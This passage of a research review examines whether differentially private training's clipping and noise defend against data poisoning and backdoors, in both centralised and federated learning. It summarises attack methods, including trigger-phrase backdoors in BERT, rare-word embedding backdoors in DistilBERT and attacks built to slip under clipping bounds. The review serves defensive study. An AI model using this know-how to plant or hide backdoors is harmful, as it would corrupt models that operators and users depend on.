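Suppose 2% of the training images are poisoned, each changed by a length of at most 1, and each model trains on 50 images. Each model then has a 64% chance of training on at least one poisoned image. Without noise, one poisoned image could, in the worst case, decide a model's vote, so up to 64% of the votes could change and no majority is safe. With noise of 0.5 on every pixel, an attack can change at most 48% of the votes. In a task with two classes, a prediction is then safe if at least 98% of the models agree on it.

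Rose and Oprea certify against much larger attacks than the other work does. When telling 1s from 7s, with triggers of length up to 1, they could prove that more than 45% of the test images would be classified correctly with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method, which added noise to the full training set without sampling, gave no useful guarantee beyond 0.5%. It keeps every poisoned image, so its noise has to grow with the square root of their number, which soon ruins the model. However, even with Rose and Oprea's method, more than half of the test images had no guarantee at 2% poisoning, on one of the easiest tasks in the field. Their method also requires the server to hold all the data, so it does not carry over directly to federated learning.

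The noise helped only in some settings. Sampling without noise always gave higher accuracy when there was no attack. Adding random errors to the labels improved the certificates only in tasks with two classes. On all ten digits, noise on the images clearly helped when the attacker could make a change of length 1 to each image, but at length 2 it added almost nothing to what sampling alone could certify.

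## Centralised experiments that separate clipping from noise

Many federated tests change the clipping bound and the noise together, which makes it impossible to tell what each contributes. Experiments on one machine are easier to repeat, and they can vary the clipping bound or the noise while holding the other fixed. The usual algorithm is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which computes a separate gradient for each training example in a small batch, shortens any gradient longer than a bound C, and adds noise to their sum. A federated server instead clips each client's whole update, so its bound limits the influence of each client rather than each example.

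For a batch of b examples with gradients g₁ to g_b, one step of DP-SGD is

w′ = w − η · [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_b) + noise] / b

where the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of zC. If z is 0, only the clipping remains. Any privacy guarantee is record-level.

### Gradient shaping

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, looked for a defence that would work without knowledge of the attack. They reasoned that all data poisoning must act through the gradient. A model that has learned something about its task gets a poisoned example wrong, and a large error usually produces a large gradient. The example also contradicts the clean data, so its gradient should point in a different direction. They called any training rule that reduces these differences in size and direction "gradient shaping". DP-SGD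 was an existing candidate, since clipping limits the gradient's size and noise disturbs its direction. They did not track the privacy loss.

To check the premise, they overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and added 100 of these images to 10,800 clean ones. The gradients from the altered images were longer than the clean gradients and pointed away from them, and both effects became more consistent as the coat became more visible. The difference in length was larger when the altered images were added during retraining of a finished model, because the clean images produced only small gradients by then.

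Backdoors fitted the premise less well. Hong and colleagues added images with a white square in one corner, all labelled "coat", which made up 1% of the training set. At first their gradients also stood out, but the difference faded during training. No clean image pairs the white square with another label, so the network can learn to associate the square with "coat" without conflicting with the clean data, and it then stops making errors on the poisoned images. Clipping can therefore hinder this kind of backdoor mainly early in training.

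They did not test DP-SGD against such a backdoor. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) describes their results on backdoors as not promising, but this can only refer to the gradient measurements. The attack that defeated DP-SGD in their experiments was untargeted.

#### Untargeted attacks

Hong and colleagues first tried random label flipping on a linear model that separates dresses from coats. With 40 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the undefended model lost 2.8% of its accuracy. Clipping gradients at 4 reduced the loss to 1.1%, and adding noise increased it again. The attack did little harm even without a defence, so the benefit of clipping was also small.

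The second attack, which Steinhardt and colleagues designed in 2017, reduced the undefended model's accuracy by 17.8%. Clipping at 4 or 8 did not help, clipping at 2 increased the drop to 21.7%, and noise made no difference. The poisoned set consisted of 3,970 copies of one picture of a coat and 350 copies of two pictures of dresses. Clipping limits each copy's gradient, but thousands of identical gradients still add up. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and anyone who looked through the data would notice the copies. In federated learning, though, colluding clients could achieve the same effect without showing the server any data.

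#### Targeted attacks

In the targeted tests, the attacker wanted the model to misclassify one chosen test example. They slightly altered a training example so that the network's internal representation of it resembled the target's, but kept its correct label. The victim then retrained an already trained model on data that included the altered example. The table gives the attack success rate, with the share of accuracy lost to the defence in brackets.

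| Attack and data | No defence | Clipping alone | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned example, shopping records | 47% | 9% (under 10%) | 9% (under 10%) |
| One poisoned example, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 21% (48%) | 21% (15%) |
| Several poisoned examples, shopping records | 100% | about 95% or more (1%) | 7% (75%) |

Clipping alone protected against a single poisoned example as well as clipping with noise did. Noise did allow a looser clipping bound on the shopping records, where the best result with noise used a bound of 4 instead of 0.1. The CIFAR-10 run with noise presumably also used a looser bound, since adding noise at the same bound would be unlikely to have restored so much accuracy. Noise can thus replace some of the clipping, and on CIFAR-10 this sacrificed less accuracy.

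Clipping could not stop an attacker with several poisoned examples. Tightening the bound from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number needed for a successful attack from 1.1 to 5.4. With the bound fixed at 4, noise with a multiplier of 0.4 stopped most attacks, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. The attacks that still worked needed 27.5 examples on average. Hong and colleagues point out that the noise stays the same size while gradients shrink during training, and suggest scaling it to recent gradients instead, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

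### The argument that privacy is not the defence

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, offer a different explanation for results like these. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A defence should make an attack less successful than it would be against ordinary training, without harming the model elsewhere.
2. If differential privacy itself were the defence, private training without clipping should also protect the model, and a smaller ε should protect it better.
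3. Private training without clipping makes the model more vulnerable, and a smaller ε makes this worse.
4. Clipping without noise, which provides no privacy, often makes the model less vulnerable.

They conclude that DP-SGD owes its success against poisoning to a robust component, probably clipping, and not to the privacy guarantee.

The demand for a comparison with ordinary training is a reply to Ma and colleagues' theorem, which limits how much poisoning can change a private model. A private model could satisfy the theorem and still do worse on the attacker's target than a non-private one, because the theorem never compares the two. Oprea and Jagielski therefore define vulnerability as

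V = (loss of the defended, poisoned model − loss of the ordinary, clean model) / (loss of the ordinary, poisoned model − loss of the ordinary, clean model)

where each loss is the model's error on the target. A perfect defence scores 0, and no defence scores 1. They call harm to other examples "friendly fire".

One experiment used objective perturbation to test private training without clipping. This method adds one random term to the function that training minimises, and approaches ordinary training as ε grows. The task was to tell handwritten 3s from 5s with a linear model. For each target, the attacker added five mislabelled copies to the training data. A separate experiment used DP-SGD with clipping and zero noise. The table shows the results for the median target.

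| Training | Accuracy | Vulnerability V | Targets better protected than without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation, ε = 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 | None |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 | None |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 | None |
| Clipping at 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |
| Clipping at 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
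| Clipping at 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.7 | Under 25% |

Friendly fire, meaning errors caused by private training rather than by poisoning, also increased as ε fell. These errors were most common on the targets that poisoning shifted most, which were the ones that most needed protection. The correlation between poisoning damage and private accuracy was −0.83.

#### Weak points

The vulnerability score, V, counts damage from the noise as damage from the attack. If poisoning raises an ordinary model's loss on the target from 0.1 to 0.5, and a private model's from 3.7 to 3.8, V is 9.25, although the attacker has added only 0.1 to the private model's loss and 0.4 to the ordinary model's. Oprea and Jagielski reply that a misclassified example is equally wrong whatever the cause. That is reasonable in a task with two classes, where any error is the error the attacker wants, but less convincing for a backdoor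 that must produce one particular answer out of many. Their result shows that this kind of private training is a bad way to protect accuracy on the target, but not that it gives the attacker more influence.

The evidence for clipping is also thin. At the best bound, clipping improved results for 12 of the 20 targets, and at the tightest bound it was clearly harmful. No experiment combined clipping with noise, so the results cannot show that noise adds nothing once clipping is in place. The paper acknowledges that Sun and colleagues found a benefit from noise beyond clipping, and that Du and colleagues reported in 2019 that private training helped to detect backdoors. It suggests that noise may affect the training of large networks in ways that it does not affect linear models.

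#### How the argument fits Hong and colleagues' data

The label-flipping results support Oprea and Jagielski, because clipping helped and noise only did harm. The results for one poisoned example on the shopping records also support them. The results for several poisoned examples seem to contradict them, because noise succeeded where clipping failed, but the noise also destroyed three quarters of the accuracy of the model it was meant to protect. A defence that does this fails their first premise.

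Hong and colleagues also trained a model on clean shopping records with DP-SGD, then retrained it on poisoned data with an ordinary algorithm. An attack with one poisoned example succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that had never been trained privately. Retraining used neither clipping nor noise, and no privacy guarantee covered the poisoned example, so the protection must have come from the model's starting point. When the attacker could use several examples, the attack again succeeded every time, although it needed 3.5 of them on average instead of 1.8.

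### Noise and clipping against text backdoors

The strongest evidence that noise matters comes from text classification. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in three kinds of classifier, the largest of which was BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million parameters. The trigger was the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of a text. For IMDb film reviews, they added 100 negative reviews, each with the trigger and the label "positive", to 25,000 training examples. The other tasks were sorting encyclopaedia entries by topic (DBPedia) and short questions by type (TREC).

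Xu and colleagues varied the clipping bound and the noise separately. Where possible, the table compares settings that reduced the attack by similar amounts. The attack success rate excludes errors that the model makes without the trigger, so it can fall slightly below zero. "Embeddings" is the simplest classifier and averages word vectors.

| Task and model | No defence: attack / accuracy | Clipping alone | Noise alone |
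|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, BERT | 91% / 88% | −1% / 85% | −1% / 85% |
| IMDb, convolutional network | 88% / 88% | 3% / 84% | 5% / 84% |
| DBPedia, BERT | 75% / 96% | 0% / 99% | 0% / 99% |
| TREC, embeddings | 99% / 87% | 12% / 68% | 14% / 76% |
| TREC, BERT | 100% / 96% | 16% / 62% | 73% / 81% |

On the first two tasks, noise and clipping worked about equally well. Either could remove the backdoor from BERT while lowering accuracy by no more than about 3 points. This contradicts the view that noise only does damage. The noise-only runs may have included some clipping, because their results at zero noise are almost identical to those for a clipping bound of 1. But that bound had no visible effect on the attack, so clipping cannot explain the improvement.

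TREC was much harder to protect, and neither method stopped the attack on BERT without a large loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the questions average only 11 words, so the trigger makes up a larger part of each text.

The BERT experiments also combined clipping and noise. At the same clipping bound, adding noise reduced attack success from 50% to 34% on IMDb and from 99% to 45% on DBPedia. A tighter bound alone or stronger noise alone would have done better on both tasks. But on TREC, the combination reduced attack success to 31% with 87% accuracy, a better balance than clipping or noise achieved alone. An operator with a difficult task therefore has some reason to use both.

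The noise provided no useful privacy. Xu and colleagues report no ε, but a noise multiplier of 0.01 was enough to remove the backdoor from BERT on DBPedia, and at that multiplier a single training step has an ε of about 5,500 (at δ = 10⁻⁵) for an example known to be in the batch. The protection therefore cannot come from the privacy guarantee. Oprea and Jagielski are right about this, even if they underestimate the effect of the noise.

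With a multiplier of 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 1% of the clipping bound, whatever the size of the gradients. Clipping at bounds from 0.001 to 1 made little difference to BERT on IMDb, so most of its gradients may have been much shorter than 1. If so, noise that is small compared with the bound could still be large compared with a typical poisoned gradient. The same applies to federated learning with a loose bound, where clipping does not shrink an attack that stays well inside the bound, but the noise may still disrupt it even when the multiplier is small.

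Individual figures call for some caution. Ordinary training of BERT on DBPedia gave lower accuracy and lower attack success than training with very little noise, but these differences look like variation between runs. According to the text, clipping at 0.0001 nearly removed the attack on the convolutional network for DBPedia, but the table lists attack success of 98.8% at that bound and 0.2% at 0.00001.

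### Private training methods compared on image backdoors

Razmi and colleagues tested backdoors on digits and on CIFAR-10, using a small patch in the corner of the image as the trigger. On CIFAR-10 they trained only the final layers of a network pretrained on other photographs. The attacker patched half the images of one class and relabelled them as another. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98% of the time and the model was 91% accurate.

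With the clipping bound fixed at 1.2, increasing the noise in DP-SGD generally lowered both attack success and accuracy. How far accuracy fell depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Changing the bound while the noise was fixed had no consistent effect. At a low learning rate, heavy noise and tight clipping seemed to help the attacker. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the model could then barely learn ordinary images but still learned the repeated patch. They think such differences in settings explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies.

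They compared DP-SGD with three other methods. PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, lets them vote on labels for new images, adds noise to the vote counts, and trains a "student" model on the resulting labels. ALIBI and LP-2ST protect only the labels. ALIBI adds noise to each label and tries to correct for it during training, while LP-2ST replaces some labels at random.

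For a weaker attack on CIFAR-10, with patches on 10% of the class, Razmi and colleagues looked for the largest ε that kept attack success to 1% or less:

| Method | Accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | 89.5% | 2 |
| DP-SGD | 88.7% | 2 |
| PATE | 85.0% | infinite (no noise) |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 |

The DP-SGD result is encouraging because the model lost less than 3 points of accuracy at ε = 2, a respectable record-level guarantee. The pretrained network made this much easier, since only the last layers were trained on noisy gradients. The 98% success rate without a defence comes from the stronger attack, so it is not a fair baseline for this table.

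ALIBI is evidence against crediting clipping with all the protection, because it randomises labels and leaves the gradients unclipped. A backdoor depends on a consistent link between the trigger and a false label, which label noise weakens directly. PATE is evidence against crediting the noise, because it did best against the strong attack on CIFAR-10 with no noise. Each of its 200 teachers saw at most a few hundred images, and the student ignored images on which too few teachers agreed. Dividing the data and requiring agreement evidently stopped the backdoor without any differential privacy.

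The formal guarantee cannot explain these results, even at ε = 2. Ten per cent of a CIFAR-10 class is 500 images, and for a group that size, ε = 2 allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰⁰. The results therefore support Oprea and Jagielski's distinction between the guarantee and the mechanism, but the useful mechanism can be noise, clipping or voting, depending on the method.

### An attack that relies on direction

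*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that relies on the direction of gradients, which clipping does not change. The attacker calculates the gradient that would make a model misclassify a chosen test image, then alters training images so that their combined gradient points the same way. The changes were nearly invisible and the labels stayed correct. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time against a newly trained network when 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set was altered.

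Private training could suppress this attack, but Geiping and colleagues lost more than 20 points of accuracy when they pushed its success below 15%. They varied the gradient noise and did not report clipping separately in this comparison, so the experiment shows how strong noise affects accuracy but provides little evidence about clipping. It also shows that an attack can work without unusually long gradients.

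### Mixing images and adding noise to them

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) applies the defence to the training data instead of the gradients. It makes each training example by averaging k randomly chosen images and their labels, a technique called mixup, and then adds Laplace noise to every pixel. Averaging dilutes a poisoned image, and the noise obscures the fine changes that an attack like Witches' Brew depends on.

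They proved that making T such images with noise of scale σ satisfies differential privacy with

ε ≤ T / (kσ)

so mixing four images makes this bound four times smaller than noise alone. The proof assumes that no two images differ by more than 1 when all the pixel differences are added up. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so two of them can differ by as much as 3,072 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. After rescaling to meet the assumption, the strongest setting that worked well in practice, noise of 16/255 on each pixel, gives an ε of hundreds of millions for 50,000 four-image mixtures. The theorem therefore provides no meaningful guarantee at the noise levels in the experiments.

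The defence worked well, and much of the benefit needed no noise. Noise was most useful against an attacker who had planned for the rest of the defence. Mixing four images at a time reduced the success rate of the Witches' Brew attack to 5%, but the rate rose to 55% when the attacker adapted the poison to the mixing. A variant that trains on the hardest of several altered copies of each image limited the adaptive attack's success rate to 20%, and adding noise of 16/255 to that variant stopped the attack completely.

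Borgnia and colleagues tested mixing images without adding noise as a defence against patch backdoors. When 10% of the images in one class had patches, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against ordinary training, 24% with mixup and 7% with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image onto another. Neither method reduced accuracy. When every image in the class had a patch, mixup failed completely, but CutMix still reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 14%.

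They also report that the Witches' Brew attack had an 86% success rate against DP-SGD, but their version clipped the average gradient of the whole batch, because the network's batch normalisation makes it impossible to treat examples separately. Shrinking the whole gradient leaves a poisoned example's share of it unchanged. The 86% therefore doesn't show how DP-SGD as usually defined would compare with mixing. The test in *Witches' Brew* used the same type of network and may have the same problem.

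### From training examples to client updates

In all these experiments the attacker supplied data and the operator's software computed the gradients. Hong and colleagues exclude model poisoning. The finding that poisoned gradients tend to be longer doesn't apply to a federated attacker who writes the update directly. The centralised results are most relevant to clients that run honest software on poisoned data. If those clients also use DP-SGD locally, each device runs the same algorithm as in these tests. But Naseri and colleagues found that local DP-SGD can help an attacker who leaves out the clipping and noise.

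The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also does not determine how many clients they need. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, tight clipping raised the number of examples needed from about one to five. In a centralised system that collects one record per person, this could mean recruiting five people. In federated learning, one client can hold all five examples, or fill its entire dataset with poison, without extra effort. Clipping the client's whole update protects better here, because the limit on the update's size stays the same however many poisoned examples the client uses.

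The attackers also had very different shares of the training. Xu and colleagues poisoned 0.4% of the film reviews, so only about one in eight batches of 32 contained a poisoned review. In Sun and colleagues' main tests, the attacker held one of the 30 places (3.3%) in every round. Noise that removes a backdoor in the first case may do much less in the second. A centralised test could come closer to the federated attack by giving one group of examples a fixed place in every batch and clipping the group's combined gradient. The test would be run with and without noise at the same clipping bound.

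Mixup is hard to transfer to federated learning because it works by blending a poisoned image with other people's clean ones, and federated clients do not pool their images. A malicious client could also skip the mixing. Voting transfers more easily, since each client could train one teacher and have one vote. It would require unlabelled images that every client may use, and each client would need enough data to train a useful model on its own, which a hospital might have but a phone with a hundred pictures probably would not.

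## Tests against attackers who adapt to clipping and noise

Clipping works best against an attacker who needs an unusually long update, and honest clients' training best corrects a backdoor that contradicts their data. An attacker who knows this can pick a backdoor that needs only short updates and that honest clients seldom correct. Sun and colleagues had tested an attacker who stayed inside the clipping bound, but their honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the digits under attack. Later attackers also chose backdoors that honest clients' data seldom contradicted.

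### Rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced "edge-case" backdoors, which target natural inputs that a model would normally get right but that hardly ever occur in the training or test data. One was meant to make a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of aeroplanes but none of Southwest's. Others were meant to make a digit classifier read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and a sentiment classifier treat praise of the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

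Some of their attackers could only poison their own data and had to run the normal training software. Others controlled the training as well and kept each update short enough to pass the defence. In the tests of defences, an attacker took part in one round out of ten, with cohorts of 10 clients for the photographs and tweets and 30 for the digits. The server either clipped updates, at 2 for images and 1.5 for tweets, or added noise of between 0.001 and 0.005 to the averaged model. (The paper lists three noise levels but assigns all of them to CIFAR-10, evidently by mistake.)

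In tests by Wang and colleagues, attackers who controlled their own training got past clipping, weak differential privacy and several robust aggregation rules. The paper plots the success rates without listing them, so it is hard to say how much each defence reduced the attack. Attackers who could only poison data also got past clipping, although it slowed them down. The paper suggests they planted the backdoor gradually over many rounds, as the linear model above predicts for a persistent attacker.

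The attack depended on the inputs being rare. It weakened as honest clients received more of the rare images with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when those clients held half of the rare images.

#### Why a short update can be enough

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that some backdoors need only a small change to the model. Many networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Suppose that an alteration of size r is enough to fool the network on each of m chosen inputs. The theorem then says that an attacker can plant a backdoor for the unaltered inputs by changing the weights of one layer by at most

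r · √m / s

where s measures how distinct the layer's responses to different examples are. Going from 10 backdoored inputs to 40 would only double this limit if r and s stayed the same.

The theorem requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are clean and poisoned examples combined, so it doesn't apply to most realistic datasets. It also shows only that a suitable change exists, and an attacker's training might not find it. The theorem is still a reason not to assume that every backdoor needs an update with a large norm.

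#### What the noise cost

Wang and colleagues varied the noise in a further test on CIFAR-10, in which ten honest clients held some of the Southwest pictures with correct labels. Enough noise could stop the edge-case backdoor, but as the noise increased, accuracy fell on the whole test set and on ordinary aeroplanes, and fell further on the Southwest planes.

This supports the earlier suggestion that noise hinders rare patterns most. An operator could easily overlook this harm, because inputs that are rare in the test data have little effect on main-task accuracy.

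### Rare words

Attackers can hide even more easily in language models, because honest clients barely change the embeddings (the vectors that represent words) of words missing from their own data. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, studied attackers who alter only the embeddings of a few rare words. The finished model gives the attacker's chosen answer to any text containing those words. Accuracy on the main task does not suffer, because the task hardly depends on these embeddings.

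The experiment used DistilBERT, a compact language model, fine-tuned to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The attacker controlled one of the 100 clients. Each round used 10 clients chosen at random, so the attacker's client would take part about five times over 50 rounds. In similar runs without a defence, the attack success rate ended at 98%.

Yoo and Kwak chose the defence settings as a sensible operator would, by looking for values that did not reduce main-task accuracy, and settled on a clipping bound of 0.5 and noise of 0.0005. These settings disrupted the backdoor slightly during training, but by the end it was nearly as successful as without the defences. Doubling the noise to 0.001 noticeably harmed main-task performance and still left the attack success rate at about 75%. Tighter clipping also weakened the backdoor but harmed main-task performance.

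The same clipping bound of 0.5 did weaken an ordinary data-poisoning attack on this task. That attack changes all the model's parameters, so its updates are longer and clipping shrinks them more. Testing only against ordinary poisoning would have made the defence look adequate.

Another simple defence worked much better. For each parameter, the server can take the median of the clients' changes instead of their average. Most clients leave a rare word's embedding almost unchanged, so the median change is close to zero however large the attacker's changes are. The attack success rate rose noticeably only when the attacker controlled 20% of all clients. But training took four to five times as long, even though the server applied the median only to the embeddings.

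### Attacks that optimise the trigger

Newer attacks on image classifiers also adjust the trigger so that the backdoor survives the other clients' training. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack under conditions that look unfavourable to the attacker. The attacker controlled one of 100 clients and attacked only during the first 50 rounds. Each round used 10 clients, so the malicious client would take part about five times. It trained on pictures with a small patch in the corner and did not know which defence the server used.

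Weak differential privacy in this test combined a clipping bound of 1 with noise of 0.0015. Qin and colleagues also tested clipping alone and two older attacks, Neurotoxin (2022) and A3FL (2023). Neurotoxin hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change much, and A3FL adapts the trigger to resist removal. The table shows the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 when the clients' data were fairly similar.

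| Attack | Malicious clients | No defence | Clipping at 1 | Clipping at 1 + noise | Clipping at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 64% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 24% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

Clipping at a bound of 1 defeated Neurotoxin but had no effect on the other two attacks. Adding noise at the same bound lowered attack success by at most two points. This is expected because, under the √T/z argument, the push of a client selected in a tenth of the 50 rounds is about 47 times the accumulated noise.

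Tightening the bound to 0.1 helped much more, especially against A3FL with one malicious client. Qin and colleagues report how much the attack changed main-task accuracy under each defence, but not how much the defence itself lowered it, so the tighter bound's effect on accuracy is unclear.

All the runs used a single random seed, so small differences mean little. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, DOPA succeeded 78% of the time without a defence, 90% with clipping and 91% with clipping and noise. The increase is more likely due to variation between runs than to the defence helping the attacker.

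#### A trigger that needs no backdoor

Qin and colleagues found that DOPA's success rate was sometimes 40 to 50% even when the server had rejected every malicious update. The trigger also worked 50% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model trained without any attackers. It had evidently become an adversarial pattern that exploits a weakness of ordinary models.

A defence that removed all the poisoning might still show an attack success rate of about 50%. DOPA's success rate against Krum was 43%, so Krum may have blocked the poisoning completely. The 100% success rate under weak differential privacy still shows that the attacker gained a lot from poisoning, but the gain is about 50 points rather than 100.

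FLAME, which combines filtering with clipping and a little noise, did poorly in the same CIFAR-10 test. It held A3FL to 8% with one malicious client, but DOPA reached 99%, well above what the trigger achieved on a clean model. On TinyImageNet, FLAME held DOPA to 2%. A strong result from a single attack and dataset is therefore weak evidence, whether it favours the attack or the defence.

#### A defence that destroyed the model

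In *Venomancer*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of FLAME, tested an attack with a barely visible trigger. The attacker can choose any target class when using the trigger. In the tests of defences, 4 of the 20 clients in each round were malicious, and training on CIFAR-10 ran for 1,000 rounds.

| Defence | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
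| None | 88% | 68% |
| Clipping at 1 | 98% | 66% |
| Weak differential privacy, σ = 0.002 on each update | 11% | 10% |

The paper claims that the attack is robust against weak differential privacy, but its results do not support this. The noise had reduced the model to random guessing, so the backdoor no longer worked. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a model that guesses at random gives the right class, or the attacker's chosen class, about 10% of the time.

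This isn't a success for the defence either, since nobody would use the resulting model. The test shows only that this amount of noise was too much for this training run. To find out whether the attack survives weak differential privacy, Nguyen and colleagues would have had to lower the noise until the model worked again.

#### Federated language models in 2026

Language models that clients fine-tune together tolerate little noise. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, the light noise was 0.0005 on every parameter of a client's update and, together with clipping, clearly reduced performance. Yoo and Kwak arrived at the same noise figure for a much smaller model, although they may have added the noise at a different point.

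That work treats the server as the attacker, so it does not test how well the noise restrains malicious clients. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) does test malicious clients, but with enough noise for a formal record-level guarantee of ε = 1. When no other defence was used, attackers who added the required noise succeeded much less often than those who left it out, which agrees with Naseri and colleagues' results for local noise.

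### The settings compared

The next table lists the tests of weak differential privacy, with two earlier experiments for comparison. The multiplier z is calculated assuming that the server clips at the stated bound and adds noise to the average, except in the Venomancer test, which adds noise to each update. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yoo and Kwak make clear whether they combined clipping with noise. If the other tests also added noise to each update, z for cohorts of 10 would be about a third of the value shown.

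| Test | S | σ | n | Malicious clients | z | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2 | up to 0.005 | 10 | 1 in every tenth round | up to 0.025 | Succeeds, no figure given |
| Yoo and Kwak, tuned noise | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 10 | 1% of all clients | 0.01 | Close to undefended level |
| Yoo and Kwak, doubled noise | 0.5 | 0.001 | 10 | 1% of all clients | 0.02 | About 75% |
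| Qin and colleagues, A3FL | 1 | 0.0015 | 10 | 1% of all clients | 0.015 | 97% |
| Qin and colleagues, DOPA | 1 | 0.0015 | 10 | 1% of all clients | 0.015 | 100% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Venomancer | 1 | 0.002 per update | 20 | 20% of every cohort | 0.009 | 11%, model at chance |
| Sun and colleagues, EMNIST | 5 | 0.025 | 30 | 1 in every round | 0.15 | Lower than with clipping alone |
| Naseri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.012 | 10 | 1 in every round | 0.012 | 14% |

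None of the newer tests reproduces the setting that made weak differential privacy look promising. Sun and colleagues' noise multiplier was at least six times as large as any in the newer tests, even on the reading of their noise that gives z = 0.15. Nguyen and colleagues say they took the defence settings from the original papers by default, but their clipping bound of 1 and noise of 0.002 are not the values Sun and colleagues report.

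A small multiplier is only part of the explanation, though. Naseri and colleagues used a z of 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and still held the attack to 14%, while DOPA reached 100% at 0.015. But they tested plain model replacement, which relies on long updates, and their much looser clipping bound made their noise eight times as large in absolute terms. We therefore cannot separate the effect of the better attack from that of the smaller noise.

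### How fair the tests are

Most of these papers aim to present a new attack, and weak differential privacy is one of many defences they test it against. The researchers put much more effort into tuning the attack than the defence. Wang and colleagues adjusted the length of the malicious updates to suit particular defences. Qin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues each tested only one noise level, so their results show that one setting failed but not whether another would have worked.

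Tests can reasonably let the attacker adapt after the defence is set, because an operator cannot count on keeping it secret. But the operator should first get to choose the clipping bound and noise carefully. Yoo and Kwak came closest to this by choosing both according to their effect on the main task. Their result is the most convincing evidence against weak differential privacy, although it comes from a single kind of attack that suits language models particularly well.

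A fairer test would train models with many combinations of clipping bound and noise level, adapt the attack to each, and report both attack success and main-task accuracy. None of these papers does this. Yoo and Kwak tuned the bound and the noise separately, so they could have missed a combination that works better than either.

The tests favour the defence in one respect, because none of the papers describes an attack designed specifically to withstand the noise. Wang and colleagues' stronger attackers adapted to the limit on length, and DOPA's attacker did not know that the server was adding noise. An attacker who planned for the noise might do better than these did.

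### Whether more noise would help

One can defend the untuned baselines by arguing that stronger noise would reduce accuracy too much, and the evidence mostly supports this. Wang and colleagues could stop the edge-case backdoor only by making the model worse. In Yoo and Kwak's test, performance on the main task fell, yet three quarters of the attacks still worked. In the Venomancer test, a fairly small σ made the model unusable.

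The size of the model probably explains much of this. ResNet-18, the network in the main DOPA and Venomancer tests, has about 11 million parameters. Raising z to 0.15 in the DOPA test would require σ = 0.015, which gives the noise a total length of about 50, while the average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1. Sun and colleagues could use more noise per parameter because their digit classifier was much smaller.

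Noise affects honest learning in every direction that matters to the main task, whereas the backdoor in the linear model depends on only one direction. This difference helps the attacker because a larger network can make the same σ more damaging to the main task without making it more effective against the backdoor.

Larger cohorts are the usual way to improve a privacy guarantee without adding noise, but they help less against poisoning. With 1,000 clients per round instead of 10, the DOPA setting would have a z of 1.5 at the same σ. If 1% of all clients were malicious, each round would include about ten of them, compared with one every ten rounds or so in the smaller cohort. Their average push per round would still be S/100, and the noise would be the same. A larger cohort helps more when the number of attackers is fixed, such as one compromised hospital in a growing consortium.

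The accuracy argument is incomplete because the papers give little information about how much accuracy an operator would have to give up. Yoo and Kwak describe the harm at σ = 0.001 as noticeable, which could mean a loss of two points or ten. An operator who fears a backdoor in a medical classifier might accept a loss that the operator of a phone keyboard would not. Xu and colleagues used noise to remove backdoors from BERT with little loss of accuracy on two tasks, although their attacker held a very small share of the data and did not adapt.

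The DOPA results suggest that combining noise with a clipping bound of 0.1 would be a more promising experiment than simply adding noise. Of the three settings, only clipping at 0.1 did much against A3FL, and at that bound the existing noise of 0.0015 would give z = 0.15, the same as in Sun and colleagues' setting. Qin and colleagues tested the tight bound and the noise separately but not together. A useful repeat would also report the main-task accuracy and subtract the trigger's success rate on a clean model.

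## Combining a real privacy guarantee with defences against malicious clients

Small noise gives little privacy in a small cohort, but the same noise can give a real guarantee if enough clients share it. It is less clear whether a server can give that guarantee and also defend against malicious clients. This depends on how many clients are malicious and whether the honest ones trust the server.

### The same noise with more clients

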